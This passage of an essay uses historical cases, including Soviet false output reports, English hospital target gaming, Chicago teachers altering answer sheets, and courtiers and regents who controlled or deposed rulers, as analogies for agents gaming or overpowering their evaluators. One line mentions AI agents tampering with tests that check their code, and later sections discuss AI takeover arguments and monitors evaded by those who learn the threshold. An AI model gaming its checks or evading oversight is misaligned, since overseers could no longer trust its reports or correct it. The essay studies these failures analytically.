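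In 1971 the Soviet government began a reform that let factories choose their own targets, and Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed how it rewarded factory directors. Suppose the planners suggest a target of 100 tonnes with a bonus of 50. The bonus rises by 1 for each tonne the director adds to the target and by 0.7 for each tonne he makes above the target he chose, and it falls by 1.3 for each tonne he falls short. If he knows he can make 120 tonnes, he earns 70 by choosing 120, 64 by choosing 100 and 67 by choosing 130. With these numbers he earns most by honestly choosing what he can make, and a director who is unsure of his output will choose a figure he has an even chance of reaching.

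The ratchet remained after the reform. Weitzman pointed out that planners would still look at recent performance when they set later plans, so a conspicuous success could still lead to a heavier burden. The longer interval between plans only made the problem less acute. He thought the scheme clever but wanted to see how it worked in practice.

### Soviet output that existed only on paper

A director who could not meet the quota might report goods that nobody had made, which Russians called *pripiski*. Soviet emigrants told Western researchers that small *pripiski* were common but large ones were rare and dangerous. Harrison examined court and party records that later became available, including summaries of 59 trials from 1946–47 and 88 party investigations that upheld complaints about events between 1943 and 1962. In the cases with enough detail to measure, the fraud averaged 25% of the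 plan in the trials and 22% in the investigations. These frauds may be larger than was typical, because they had to be discovered and officials had to choose to record them.

Customers soon noticed when goods didn't arrive, so most frauds needed accomplices. In August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its monthly plan, though it needed another two weeks to finish the work. The regional party secretary found out about the next month's shortfall, but instead of exposing the factory he told its director to catch up quietly. On 2 October the factory reported that it had met 100.3% of its September plan, but it didn't reach the quota until 15 October. Between those dates, the minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew it didn't deserve the prize and grumbled, which is probably how the party's investigators heard about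 the fraud.

The party secretary was meant to judge the factories in his region, but Moscow judged him by whether they met their plans, so he had good reason to help with a deception. The average party investigation involved five offenders, and in the largest, Harrison counted 76 people who knew about the fraud. Insiders who reported fraud often suffered for it, because the colleagues and bosses they accused were much closer to them than the authorities in Moscow.

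The worst public scandal followed Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's promise to match American meat consumption by 1965. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief in the province of Riazan, made extravagant pledges, and other regions copied him. They slaughtered huge numbers of animals, counted the same meat repeatedly as it moved between provinces, and reported future deliveries as if already made. The scandal broke in January 1961, when the gap between the reports and the food people had was too large to hide, and Larionov shot himself.

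The number of party investigations into false accounting peaked in 1960, at the height of the campaign. Closer scrutiny probably doesn't explain the increase, because the party's control commission later apologised for neglecting the warnings it received. The average loss was also larger in years with more cases, so the extra cases were not trivial offences. This suggests that fraud grew with the plan's ambition and the pressure to meet it. Directors are unlikely to have become much more skilful at fraud in a couple of years. But the investigations averaged fewer than five a year, so the pattern is not very secure.

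### The Great Leap Forward

False reports did far more harm in China. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, merging farms into huge communes and promising enormous harvests. Local officials competed to report record yields, and the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for that year. It later reduced the figure to 250 million, and statisticians settled on about 200 million.

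The reports were dangerous because the state used them to decide how much grain to take. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes and the state takes 30% of whatever the village reports. The village keeps 70 tonnes if local officials report the truth, but only 40 if they report 200 tonnes, because the state then takes 60. The state took about a quarter of the country's grain in 1957 and about two-fifths in 1959, when the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes. Estimates of deaths from the famine mostly range from 15 million to 45 million.

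Some officials tried to correct the figures. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the exaggeration in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against "rightists" who shared his doubts. After that, a local official who reported a shortage risked looking disloyal, and some officials searched for grain that they accused peasants of hiding. No office could falsify hunger, so it was an independent check on the harvest reports, but the leadership had given people strong reasons not to report it.

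Economists have tried to measure whether ambition made provincial leaders more extreme. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), James Kung and Shuo Chen compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who ranked just below them. Alternates had more to gain from Mao's approval because they could still hope for full membership, whereas full members had little chance of reaching the Politburo, the next level up. Kung and Chen found that excess grain procurement was about 3% higher under alternates and linked this to a higher death rate.

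Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao disputed this in 2014. They questioned whether alternates had stronger career incentives, and argued that political loyalty deserved more attention. The two motives are hard to separate, because an ambitious provincial leader and a sincere follower of Mao would both have sent a lot of grain to the state. Kung and Chen's measure is also limited here because it covers how much grain leaders took, not how far they lied about the harvest.

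Another explanation of the famine depends less on lying. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that, unusually, rural death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. They attributed this to a rigid procurement system, in which the state set each region's contribution according to the harvest it expected, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest fell short. A government that received honest reports too slowly could have made the same mistake, though false reports of abundance made this government's expectations less accurate. The famine is therefore not a clean measure of the harm gaming can do alone, but it does show how much harm can follow when an evaluator acts on false reports of success and punishes the people who try to correct them.

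### Waiting times in the English health service

In England, targets seem to have brought real improvements as well as gaming. From 2001 the government published yearly star ratings for the trusts that ran hospitals, ambulances and other health services. The ratings combined about 50 measures, including a few key targets such as waiting times. A bad rating publicly embarrassed a trust and put its managers at greater risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called the approach "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings, so they provide a comparison.

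At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. The share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. In England's emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using them.

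From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only about 40% in 1999–2000. Once the target counted heavily towards star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. However, inspectors found evidence that a third of the trusts had "corrected" their response times. If a service records its times honestly, the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. In the example Bevan and Hood give, the corrected figures spike sharply at eight minutes, which strongly implies that someone had changed the records of responses that took between eight and nine minutes so that they met the target.

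Trusts also had wide discretion over what to count. One ambulance trust might class fewer than 10% of its emergency calls as life-threatening and another more than 50%, and trusts started timing their responses at different points. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances until they could be seen within four hours of entering the building. Others met a target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

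Patient surveys provided a partial check on the official figures. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. The gap suggests that the official figures were too favourable, although patients may misremember how long they waited. The rise in the survey figure suggests that the service did improve. Bevan and Hood would not say how much of the reported progress was genuine. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by Bevan's university, LSE, had no doubt that the targets had cut waiting times sharply.

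The higher stakes appear to have produced both the extra effort and some of the gaming. Bevan and Hood cite studies in which between 7% and 33% of the organisations examined had gamed a target, and they suspected that the share was growing. Honest managers could see that their rivals gained from gaming and that their own honesty put them at a disadvantage. The trusts also had better information than the government, because they supplied much of the data used to rate them and nobody audited it systematically. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, and five of those cases had emerged only after pressure from outsiders. Ministers wanted good results too, so they had little reason to look for bad data.

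Bevan and Hood recommended unannounced visits and some uncertainty about how inspectors would measure performance. They illustrate why with Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have stopped killing for a time when he thought he was under suspicion, and if he had known the alarm threshold, he could probably have stayed below it. A monitor may therefore work well on records people made before they knew about it and much worse on later ones, particularly against someone clever enough to adjust.

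### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) used pupils' answer sheets from 1990s Chicago to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on standardised tests in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year. The teachers did not know that economists would later check the sheets for signs of cheating. Those who cheated might fill in correct answers after the pupils had finished, much as some AI agents have tampered with the tests meant to check their code.

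Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating in eight years of results. One was a class whose scores jumped and then grew unusually little, or fell, the following year. They ranked each class's gain on a scale from 0 to 1, then added the square of this year's rank to the square of one minus next year's rank. A class at 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 0.95² + 0.90² = 1.71, while one at 0.50 in both years scores 0.50. A talented teacher's pupils keep what they have learned, so their class might be at 0.95 and then 0.50, for a score of 1.15.

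The other sign was a strange pattern of answers. A cheating teacher in a hurry may change the answers to the same run of questions for many pupils, leaving a block of identical answers in the middle of the test. Pupils may also get hard questions right while missing easy ones. Jacob and Levitt found that strange answers had little connection with jumps in scores in most classes, but that big jumps were much more common among the classes with the strangest answers. They estimated how many classes would show both signs by chance and treated the excess as cheating.

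In 2002 the Chicago schools let them test the method. A few weeks after the annual test, more than 100 classes took a second test under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows how much pupils had gained since the previous year, according to each test. The citywide average gain on the first test was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in mathematics.

| Type of class | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, first test | Mathematics, retest |
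|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

Pupils in the suspected classes lost much of their apparent progress, while those who seemed to have good teachers kept nearly all of theirs. Some suspected teachers had apparently been hiding poor teaching behind average results, so an inspector who looked only for very large gains would have missed them.

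Cheating also grew with the stakes. In 1996 the city began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national standard in reading, and it soon stopped promoting pupils in some grades who failed the tests. These policies had no significant effect on cheating in high-achieving classes, which were at little risk from them. In a class whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65. These increases are large compared with the average rate of 1.1% on the same strict definition. Cheating also depended on opportunity. It was about 50% more likely when teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and 65% less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a cheating teacher had to deal with two different sets of answers.

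The effect of skill is harder to measure because skilful cheats are less likely to appear in the figures. Jacob and Levitt inserted artificial cheating into real answer sheets to see what their method would miss. It caught just under 60% of cases when they corrected six answers in one block for half the class, but only 34% when they scattered the corrections. The method was less likely to flag classes in schools whose teachers had attended more prestigious universities, perhaps because those teachers cheated less or because they hid it better. Most evidence about gaming has the same problem, since investigators learn mainly about the people they catch.

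Cheating sometimes involved more than one teacher. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating classes tended to cluster in certain schools. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?* found that large scandals tend to arise when school and district leaders coordinate the cheating, much as Soviet officials helped their factories deceive Moscow. Even so, several earlier studies that Jacob and Levitt cite suggest that rewarding and punishing schools for test results can raise pupils' achievement. Jacob and Levitt thought proper test security could greatly reduce the kind of cheating they had found at fairly low cost, though schools could still game the results in other ways.

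### Checking economic growth from space

A school district can retest its pupils, but nobody has the authority to order a dictator to measure his economy again, so economists have tried to use satellite images instead. Cities and factories generally give off more light as an economy grows, and governments don't control the images. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares night-time light with official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output.

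Invented numbers can illustrate Martinez's method. Suppose that when a country's lights grow by 10%, a democracy typically reports GDP growth of 3% and an autocracy reports 4%. If light tracks real growth equally well in both, the autocracy has exaggerated its growth by a third. Using data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, this would turn a true rate of 2% into a reported 2.7%. Over 20 years, an economy that had really grown by 49% would appear to have grown by 70%.

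Light may not track growth equally well everywhere, since autocracies might have different industries or electricity networks, for example. Martinez adjusted for many such differences and still found a gap. The timing of the gap is stronger evidence. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became too rich to qualify for foreign aid and so had less reason to look poor. The gap also appeared only in parts of GDP that outsiders could not easily verify. A permanent difference in street lighting would not explain these patterns. The size of the exaggeration is less certain, since the earlier version put it at 15% to 30% for the most authoritarian governments.

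*Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth* also used night lights and argued that authoritarian governments overstate their growth more than democracies do. But elected governments are still tempted to overstate it. Chan and his co-authors studied democracies and found that an overstatement of about 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in voters' support for the government. This order of events is consistent with the idea that flattering figures win votes, but doesn't prove it.

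*Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (July 2026) gives a reason for more caution about the satellites. It compared newer, sharper images with local data from Brazil, Italy, the United States, Indonesia and Kenya. At the finest scales, economic activity rose roughly in proportion to light in Italy, the United States and Brazil. According to the study, this relationship does not hold everywhere, and errors are larger where there is little light. The study compares areas within countries instead of testing dictators' national figures, so it does not refute Martinez. But it suggests that an estimate for one poor, dimly lit country could be badly wrong even if the average across many countries is about right.

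Satellite images of lights at night have been a useful check partly because governments had little reason to manipulate them. If lenders began to set interest rates by the brightness of a country's cities, Goodhart's law would apply to the lights as well, and a government short of money might leave them on all night to get a lower rate.

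## Courtiers, regents and guards who controlled or replaced rulers

Some courtiers, regents and palace guards had a chance to replace the rulers they served, and a few took it. Soviet factory directors and English hospital managers could deceive the government but had no hope of replacing it. Most of what historians know about these courtiers, regents and guards comes from writers who lived later or served the winning side, so this evidence is less reliable than a retest or a hospital survey. But there are few other cases in which an approval-seeker had enough power to use all six responses.

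### Plutarch and Machiavelli on flatterers

The Greek essayist Plutarch, in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (translated in 1927), explained around AD 100 how to tell a flatterer from a friend. He worried less about spongers who turn up at dinner time than about the sober, busy flatterer who wants to know every secret and never seems to flatter. This flatterer even criticises his patron, because people take frankness as a sign of friendship. But he complains about badly placed furniture or an untidy haircut, and says nothing if the patron squanders his money or neglects his children. Some flatterers even submit to physical pain, as when companions of King Mithridates, who fancied himself a doctor, volunteered for surgery.

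Plutarch advises testing a friend before you need him, as you would test a coin. One test is to pretend to change your mind. If you used to praise public life and now praise retirement, a flatterer will agree both times. Another is to offer absurd advice and see whether he objects. You can also watch how he treats your other friends. A flatterer fears comparison with them, so he drives them away. Plutarch likens him to a bad painter of cockerels who told his servant to keep real ones away from the picture.

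Some of these tests require more knowledge than others. A king can test an adviser with an absurd proposal only if he knows it is absurd, which is easy if he proposes marching an army across a lake and much harder if he proposes a new coinage. To tell whether an adviser is criticising the right faults, he must know which of his faults are serious. Pretending to change his mind requires less knowledge. A king with no idea whether a canal should run north or south can favour north on Monday and south on Friday, and an adviser who calls each plan clearly the better one must have been wrong at least once. But an honest adviser may defer to reasons he thinks the king has, and a clever flatterer who suspects a test can object for a while before giving in. Watching how an adviser treats his rivals takes no expertise, but it works only while the king still hears from those rivals.

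Plutarch also repeats a remark by the philosopher Carneades that riding is the only thing princes learn properly. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling opponents let them win, but a horse throws a bad rider whoever he is. The horse gives even a prince who knows nothing about horses an independent check on his skill, but few of a king's decisions are tested as quickly and impartially.

In *The Prince*, written in 1513, Machiavelli argues that a prince can discourage flattery only by showing that the truth doesn't offend him, but that people stop respecting him if everyone may tell him the truth. He therefore recommends that the prince choose a few wise advisers and let only them speak freely, and only when asked. The prince should question them about everything, show anger if he finds that one has held something back, and then decide for himself.

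Machiavelli admits that this won't help a prince who lacks judgement. If such a prince has several advisers, each will pursue his own interests, and the prince won't be able to see through them or reconcile their advice. If he leaves everything to one very able man, he may be well governed for a time, but the man will soon take his state. The models of dictators and viziers reach a similar conclusion. Erasmus, a contemporary who disagreed with Machiavelli about most things, also disliked flatterers. He even considered the death penalty for them, according to Genealogies of Modernity's *Steering Clear of Sycophants*, but that would deter only the flatterers whom somebody could recognise.

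### Sejanus and the emperor's letters

Lucius Aelius Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguard of Tiberius, who ruled Rome from AD 14 to 37. Its 10,000 or so men were the only sizeable force in Italy. Tacitus, in *The Annals*, says that Sejanus gathered the Guard from its scattered quarters into a single camp and then urged Tiberius to leave the capital for somewhere quieter. Once Tiberius was away from Rome, Sejanus would decide who saw him, and the emperor's letters would pass through Sejanus's hands because soldiers carried most of them.

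The emperor Tiberius left Rome in AD 26 and never returned. That year, rocks fell on a dinner party in a seaside cave, and rescuers found Sejanus on his hands and knees, shielding the emperor with his body. *Seianus Augustus* (Champlin, 2012) describes what followed. Tiberius now trusted Sejanus completely and settled on Capri. By AD 28, people said that nobody could become consul, the highest regular office, without Sejanus's help. Senators waited for him in the fields and on the shore near Capri, and flattered his doorkeepers. Later, people sacrificed to his statues as they did to the emperor's.

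On 18 October 31 an officer named Macro brought a letter from Tiberius to the Senate and told Sejanus that it would make him almost the emperor's equal. The senators cheered Sejanus. But the letter rambled and soon included small criticisms of him, and the men around him edged away. It ended with a request to put him under guard. The Senate condemned him, and he was dead by evening. His soldiers did nothing to save him, because Tiberius had secretly given Macro command of the Guard and Macro had sent them back to their camp with a promise of money.

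Sejanus had controlled much of what his evaluator heard, but his power still came from that evaluator. Champlin points out that Sejanus held no public office until the last year of his life. He could not survive once Tiberius distrusted him and found another messenger. The Jewish historian Josephus, writing some sixty years later, says that Antonia, the emperor's sister-in-law, sent a trusted slave to Capri with a letter warning Tiberius. Some modern historians doubt this, but if it is true, Sejanus fell because he did not intercept her letter.

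It is much less clear that Sejanus meant to replace Tiberius. Everyone who described his career in detail after his death knew how it ended. Most of the book in which Tacitus described Sejanus's fall is lost, so historians have to rely on later and inferior writers for the supposed conspiracy, as Donne observed in *Tacitus*. Champlin accepts the view that there is no good evidence for a conspiracy. He also thinks that Tacitus moved some of Sejanus's honours to several years before he received them, which made his ambition look older than it was.

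Tacitus accuses Sejanus of poisoning Drusus, the son of the emperor Tiberius, but the evidence came out eight years later and came partly from torture. He rejects a more elaborate rumour that Sejanus tricked Tiberius into handing Drusus the poison. He remarks that people would believe any monstrous story about Sejanus because they hated him and the emperor so much.

### The deer that officials called a horse

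Zhao Gao, a minister of China's Qin dynasty, was one of the few people who knew when the First Emperor died on a journey in 210 BC. This group hid the body in a carriage, disguised the smell with salted fish and forged an order making a younger son, Huhai, the heir. Zhao Gao then persuaded the new emperor to stay in the inner palace and let Zhao Gao deal with officials for him.

In 207 BC Zhao Gao was considering treason but wasn't sure that the other officials would obey him, so he presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the people around him. Some said nothing, some said it was a horse and others said it was a deer. Zhao Gao had those who said it was a deer charged with crimes, and after that everyone was terrified of him. In one version, the emperor began to doubt his own mind and sent for a diviner.

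Plutarch's test uses absurd advice to help a patron find people who will tell him the truth, whereas Zhao Gao called a deer a horse to find officials who would lie to the emperor for him. An official who supported a doubtful policy might have been sincere, but nobody could honestly mistake a deer for a horse. Zhao Gao's test also made the emperor's other advisers useless to the emperor, because from then on their agreement showed only that they feared Zhao Gao.

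Soon afterwards, Zhao Gao forced the emperor to kill himself. The same history says that he then put on the imperial seal, but the officials, who had been willing to lie for him, would not accept him as ruler. He had to give the throne to another member of the royal family, Ziying, who had him killed.

All this comes from Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, under the dynasty that had replaced the Qin and had reason to blacken its memory. Amelia Ying Qin, in *History and Lore*, identifies invented passages in a different chapter of his work. This is a reason to be wary of the deer story, with its neat moral, though it doesn't show that he invented it. In a bamboo manuscript that Peking University acquired in 2009, the dying emperor himself approves Huhai, which contradicts the story of the forged order.

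### Grandfathers of emperors

The Fujiwara, a noble family, dominated Japan's emperors for about two centuries without becoming emperors themselves. The head of the family would marry his daughter to an emperor or a crown prince. Her son normally spent his early years with her relatives, and if he came to the throne as a child, his grandfather or uncle governed as regent. An emperor who grew up and became difficult could expect pressure to abdicate in favour of another child.

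Fujiwara no Yoshifusa began this pattern in 858, when his eight-year-old grandson became emperor. In 884 his successor, Mototsune, replaced a violent teenage emperor with a mild man in his fifties. Fujiwara no Michinaga, the most powerful of them, married four daughters to emperors, and three of his grandsons reigned. At a banquet in 1018 he recited a poem comparing his power to a full moon.

The evidence here is much better than for Sejanus or Zhao Gao. Courtiers kept diaries, and part of Michinaga's survives in his own handwriting. The poem survives because a rival at the banquet wrote it down. These and other records show that the family's control was less complete than a short account suggests. There was no regent between 891 and 930, for example, or between 949 and 967.

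The Fujiwara probably had little to gain by taking the throne. Only descendants of the sun goddess were supposed to reign, so a usurper would have damaged the belief that gave the emperor's decrees their authority and given other nobles a reason to unite against him. As regents, the Fujiwara could already draft the decrees, and although they still needed the emperor's approval for every appointment, they had raised him.

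The Fujiwara regents' control depended on having grandsons who became emperor. Michinaga's son Yorimichi governed for half a century, but none of the women he placed at court had a son who took the throne. In 1068 an adult whose mother was an imperial princess became emperor. He set up an office to examine the titles to great estates, including those of the Fujiwara. From 1086 retired emperors ran the government much as the regents had, by controlling young emperors who were their own sons and grandsons. The Fujiwara kept the title of regent until the nineteenth century, long after it had lost most of its importance.

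### The mayors who became kings

The Frankish mayors of the palace began as managers of the royal household, in a kingdom that covered much of modern France and western Germany. By the end of the seventh century, one family of mayors led the armies and rewarded followers with land and offices, while the Merovingian kings kept the title. Like the Fujiwara, the mayors had made their evaluator, the king, depend on them, but they also had an army.

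The mayors took a long time to use their power against the Merovingian dynasty. In the 650s a mayor named Grimoald put his own son on the throne, and rival Franks killed Grimoald for it. His relative Charles Martel was much stronger and ruled without a king from 737, but never took the title himself. In 743 Charles's sons made another Merovingian, Childeric III, king, perhaps because other nobles were more willing to obey a mayor who acted in a king's name.

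Charles's son Pippin solved the problem by turning to the pope for approval. According to the Frankish annals, he sent two churchmen to ask Pope Zachary whether it was right for the Franks to have kings with no power. Zachary answered that it was better to call the man who held the power king. In 751 the Franks made Pippin king, and Childeric went to a monastery. The popes also had something to gain. In 754 Zachary's successor travelled north to anoint Pippin and ask for his help against the Lombards, who were threatening Rome.

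Much of this story comes from writers who served Pippin's descendants. Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne, describes the last Merovingians as useless men with long hair who travelled in ox-carts. The annals date from about forty years after the event, and some historians doubt that Zachary was ever asked. Original court records also suggest that the Merovingians kept some power until quite late. They show King Childebert III, who reigned from 694 to 711, deciding property disputes against the sons of his own mayor. The mayors certainly replaced the kings, but the kings may have had more power, and kept it longer, than the new dynasty wanted people to think.

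### The guards who sold an empire

In 41, ten years after the Praetorian Guard abandoned Sejanus, one of its officers led the murder of the emperor Caligula. While the Senate debated whether to restore the republic, the soldiers proclaimed Caligula's uncle Claudius emperor. Claudius promised each of them 15,000 sesterces, several years' pay.

In 193 a group of Praetorian guardsmen killed the emperor Pertinax, less than three months into his reign, because he had tried to restore discipline and had paid them less than they hoped for. Two senators then bid for the throne, one inside the Guard's camp and the other shouting from outside the wall. Didius Julianus won by promising each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. He ruled for about nine weeks. Septimius Severus, who commanded an army on the Danube, marched on Rome, and Julianus died when his support collapsed. Severus dismissed the whole Guard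 and replaced it with soldiers from his own legions.

The guardsmen had more force than anyone else in Rome, but they couldn't collect taxes or govern provinces, so they always needed an emperor to pay them. The emperor was their evaluator, and they could replace one who disappointed them, but they had to find another at once. They also weren't strong enough to protect their choice from a larger army elsewhere.

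Two historians who lived through the events of 193 described them. One, Cassius Dio, was a senator in Rome at the time, so the outline of the story is fairly secure. But he despised the soldiers and, like Sejanus's enemies, had good reason to make the story memorable. The famous "auction" may be partly his hostile description of an ordinary custom, since new emperors generally gave the Guard money and in 193 there happened to be two candidates.

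### What happened to child monarchs

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson used the example of a rich or royal twelve-year-old to question whether abler agents are worse for their principals. *And the AI would have got away with it too*, a reply to Hanson, lists children who did badly. The uncle of twelve-year-old Edward V of England deposed him, and the chief minister of ten-year-old Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in modern Thailand, deposed him after 36 days. The list also includes China's Guangxu Emperor, but he was 27 when the dowager empress Cixi put him under house arrest. She had handed power to him when he grew up, and took it back when he attempted large reforms.

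A list of disasters leaves out the child rulers whose regents served them well. *The Royal Minorities of Medieval and Early Modern England* (2020), a review of Charles Beem's book, names the six kings of England in that period who took the throne as minors. The table shows what happened to each while others governed for him.

| King | Age at accession | Who governed at first | How the minority ended |
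|---|---|---|---|
| Henry III (1216) | 9 | William Marshal, an elderly knight | He took full power at 19 |
| Edward III (1327) | 14 | His mother and her ally, Roger Mortimer | He seized power at 17 and had Mortimer hanged |
| Richard II (1377) | 10 | Councils of nobles and officials | He declared himself of age at 22 |
| Henry VI (1422) | Under 1 | A council that included his uncles | He began to rule at 15 |
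| Edward V (1483) | 12 | His uncle Richard, as protector | Richard took the throne within three months |
| Edward VI (1547) | 9 | His uncle, the Duke of Somerset | He died of an illness at 15 |

Only one of the six lost his throne as a child. Richard II and Henry VI lost theirs as adults, when they could choose their own advisers. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they don't suggest that regents usually kept the power they held on the king's behalf. Ward's *Royal Childhood and Child Kingship* studied eight cases from north-western Europe between about 1050 and 1250 and also concluded that historians had exaggerated the disorder under boy kings.

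Other nobles did much to restrain regents. When Henry V died in 1422, his brother Humphrey claimed the regency for the baby Henry VI. The lords refused and made Humphrey a protector with limited powers who had to work with a council. Henry VIII's will named sixteen executors to govern England together until Edward VI grew up. One of them, Somerset, quickly took charge, but the others overthrew him two years later. Some scholars believe that royal councils and Parliament grew partly because kings came to the throne as children.

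The law set when a regency ended. A French ordinance of 1374 let kings come of age at thirteen, and the king who issued it also planned to have different people govern the kingdom and look after his heir. When Louis XV became king in 1715, aged five, his regent was Philippe of Orléans, who was next in line to the throne under the treaties then in force. Gossips had already accused Philippe of poisoning the boy's parents and elder brother, who all died within a few weeks in 1712. Yet he handed over power in 1723, the week the king turned thirteen.

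A regent's family ties to a child ruler could protect the child or endanger him. A mother who served as regent could seldom inherit the crown herself and would lose her position if her son died, so her interests were close to his. An uncle might be next in line and gain from the boy's death. The fifteenth-century English judge John Fortescue wrote that making a child's heir his guardian was like giving a lamb to a wolf. Edward V's mother and uncle each feared what the other would do with control of the boy, and their quarrel gave the uncle his opportunity to take the throne. He also needed a legal excuse, so he produced evidence, probably invented, that Edward was illegitimate, as Unofficial Royalty's *Protectors and Regents of England* relates.

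Religion protected Henry III, who became king during a civil war, when a French prince held much of England. The pope was Henry's overlord, and the pope's legate treated the war against Henry's enemies as a crusade. In the Byzantine Empire, reverence for the ruling family led two generals to rule alongside the child emperors instead of removing them. Nikephoros Phokas made himself emperor in 963 alongside the five-year-old Basil II and his brother, and married their mother. John Tzimiskes murdered Nikephoros in 969 and took his place. After Tzimiskes died in 976, Basil reigned for almost fifty years.

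A regent's good behaviour while the ruler is a child doesn't show what he will do later. Chinese tradition honours the Duke of Zhou, who governed for his young nephew in the eleventh century BC and gave up power when the king was old enough, even though people had accused him of wanting the throne. Wang Mang became regent for a boy emperor in 1 BC and was famous for his modesty and generosity. When the boy died, Wang chose an infant as heir, and in AD 9 he took the throne himself. The poet Bai Juyi later wrote that if both men had died early, while the duke was under suspicion and Wang was still humble, nobody would have known which was loyal. Cotra's eight-year-old heir would have the same trouble judging candidates by a work trial. These sources also need some caution, because the accounts of the duke are idealised and the main history of Wang comes from the dynasty that regained the throne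 from him.

### How often rulers lost their thrones

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) provides a base rate for cases like these. It records how 961 monarchs in 42 European states left office between 1000 and 1800. Its main count of depositions includes monarchs whom domestic enemies forced out or murdered and those who died in civil wars. A narrower count, from an existing reference book, leaves out nearly all the murders and civil-war deaths.

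| How the crown passed on | Monarchs | Deposed, main count | Deposed, narrower count | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the eldest son (primogeniture) | 451 | 16% | 8% | 22 years |
| By election | 386 | 49% | 21% | 15 years |
| To the eldest male kinsman, often a brother | 124 | 57% | 43% | 10 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell explain the pattern by what courtiers and heirs could expect to gain by waiting. If an ageing king has no clear heir, his courtiers have little reason to stay loyal, because there will be nobody to reward them for it after he dies. If the heir is a brother of about the same age, he may never reign unless he acts soon. A son who is twenty years younger has time to wait, and the courtiers can transfer their loyalty to him before he takes the throne. Kings succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have been deposed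 as kings succeeded by sons.

When Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state with itself under different succession rules, the risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. This comparison helps address the possibility that kings under primogeniture were safer because strong kings may have found it easier to introduce the rule. Primogeniture also gave kingdoms more young and untested rulers, so it seems to have protected kings without making them better at judging their advisers.

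Age at accession mattered less, and the risk of deposition rose with age, contrary to what stories of murdered princes suggest. The risk was about 2% higher for each extra year of age at accession, so someone who came to the throne at 10 would face about 45% less risk than someone who came to it at 40. The result is tentative because it was not statistically significant under the narrower count. It is also a single trend across all ages, so it could hide a special danger to small children if men in their twenties were much safer than men in their fifties.

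The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. The University of Cambridge's account of his work says young monarchs were especially likely to die violently, but gives no figure. This does not directly contradict Kokkonen and Sundell's finding. They counted depositions of every kind and adjusted for differences between states, while Eisner studied killings and began four centuries earlier, when murder was more common.

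The comparison by age is the one that matters for Hanson's argument. A commenter discussing *And the AI would have got away with it too* pointed out that if advisers deposed child rulers no more often than adult ones, a wide gap in wisdom between principal and agent would not seem to make things worse. The European figures lean that way. The commenter also noted that the advisers in such a sample are all about equally wise, so it can't show what a much wiser one would do. The record of child rulers suggests a second limit, because other adults watched over the regent on the child's behalf and understood war, money and law about as well as he did.

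About 22% of the monarchs in Eisner's study died violently, but this includes accidents and deaths in battle. Murders made up 15% of all deaths, or about 10 per 1,000 years of rule. Many of the killers had never sought the victim's approval. Some were neighbouring kings who wanted territory, some were avenging an insult or a rape, and a few were strangers, such as the man who stabbed Yusuf I of Granada as the king prayed in a mosque. Murder by a rival for the throne was the most common kind, and many of those rivals were relatives with followers of their own. Neither study counts flatterers separately, so the 15% and 16% figures don't measure how likely a flatterer is to turn on his ruler.

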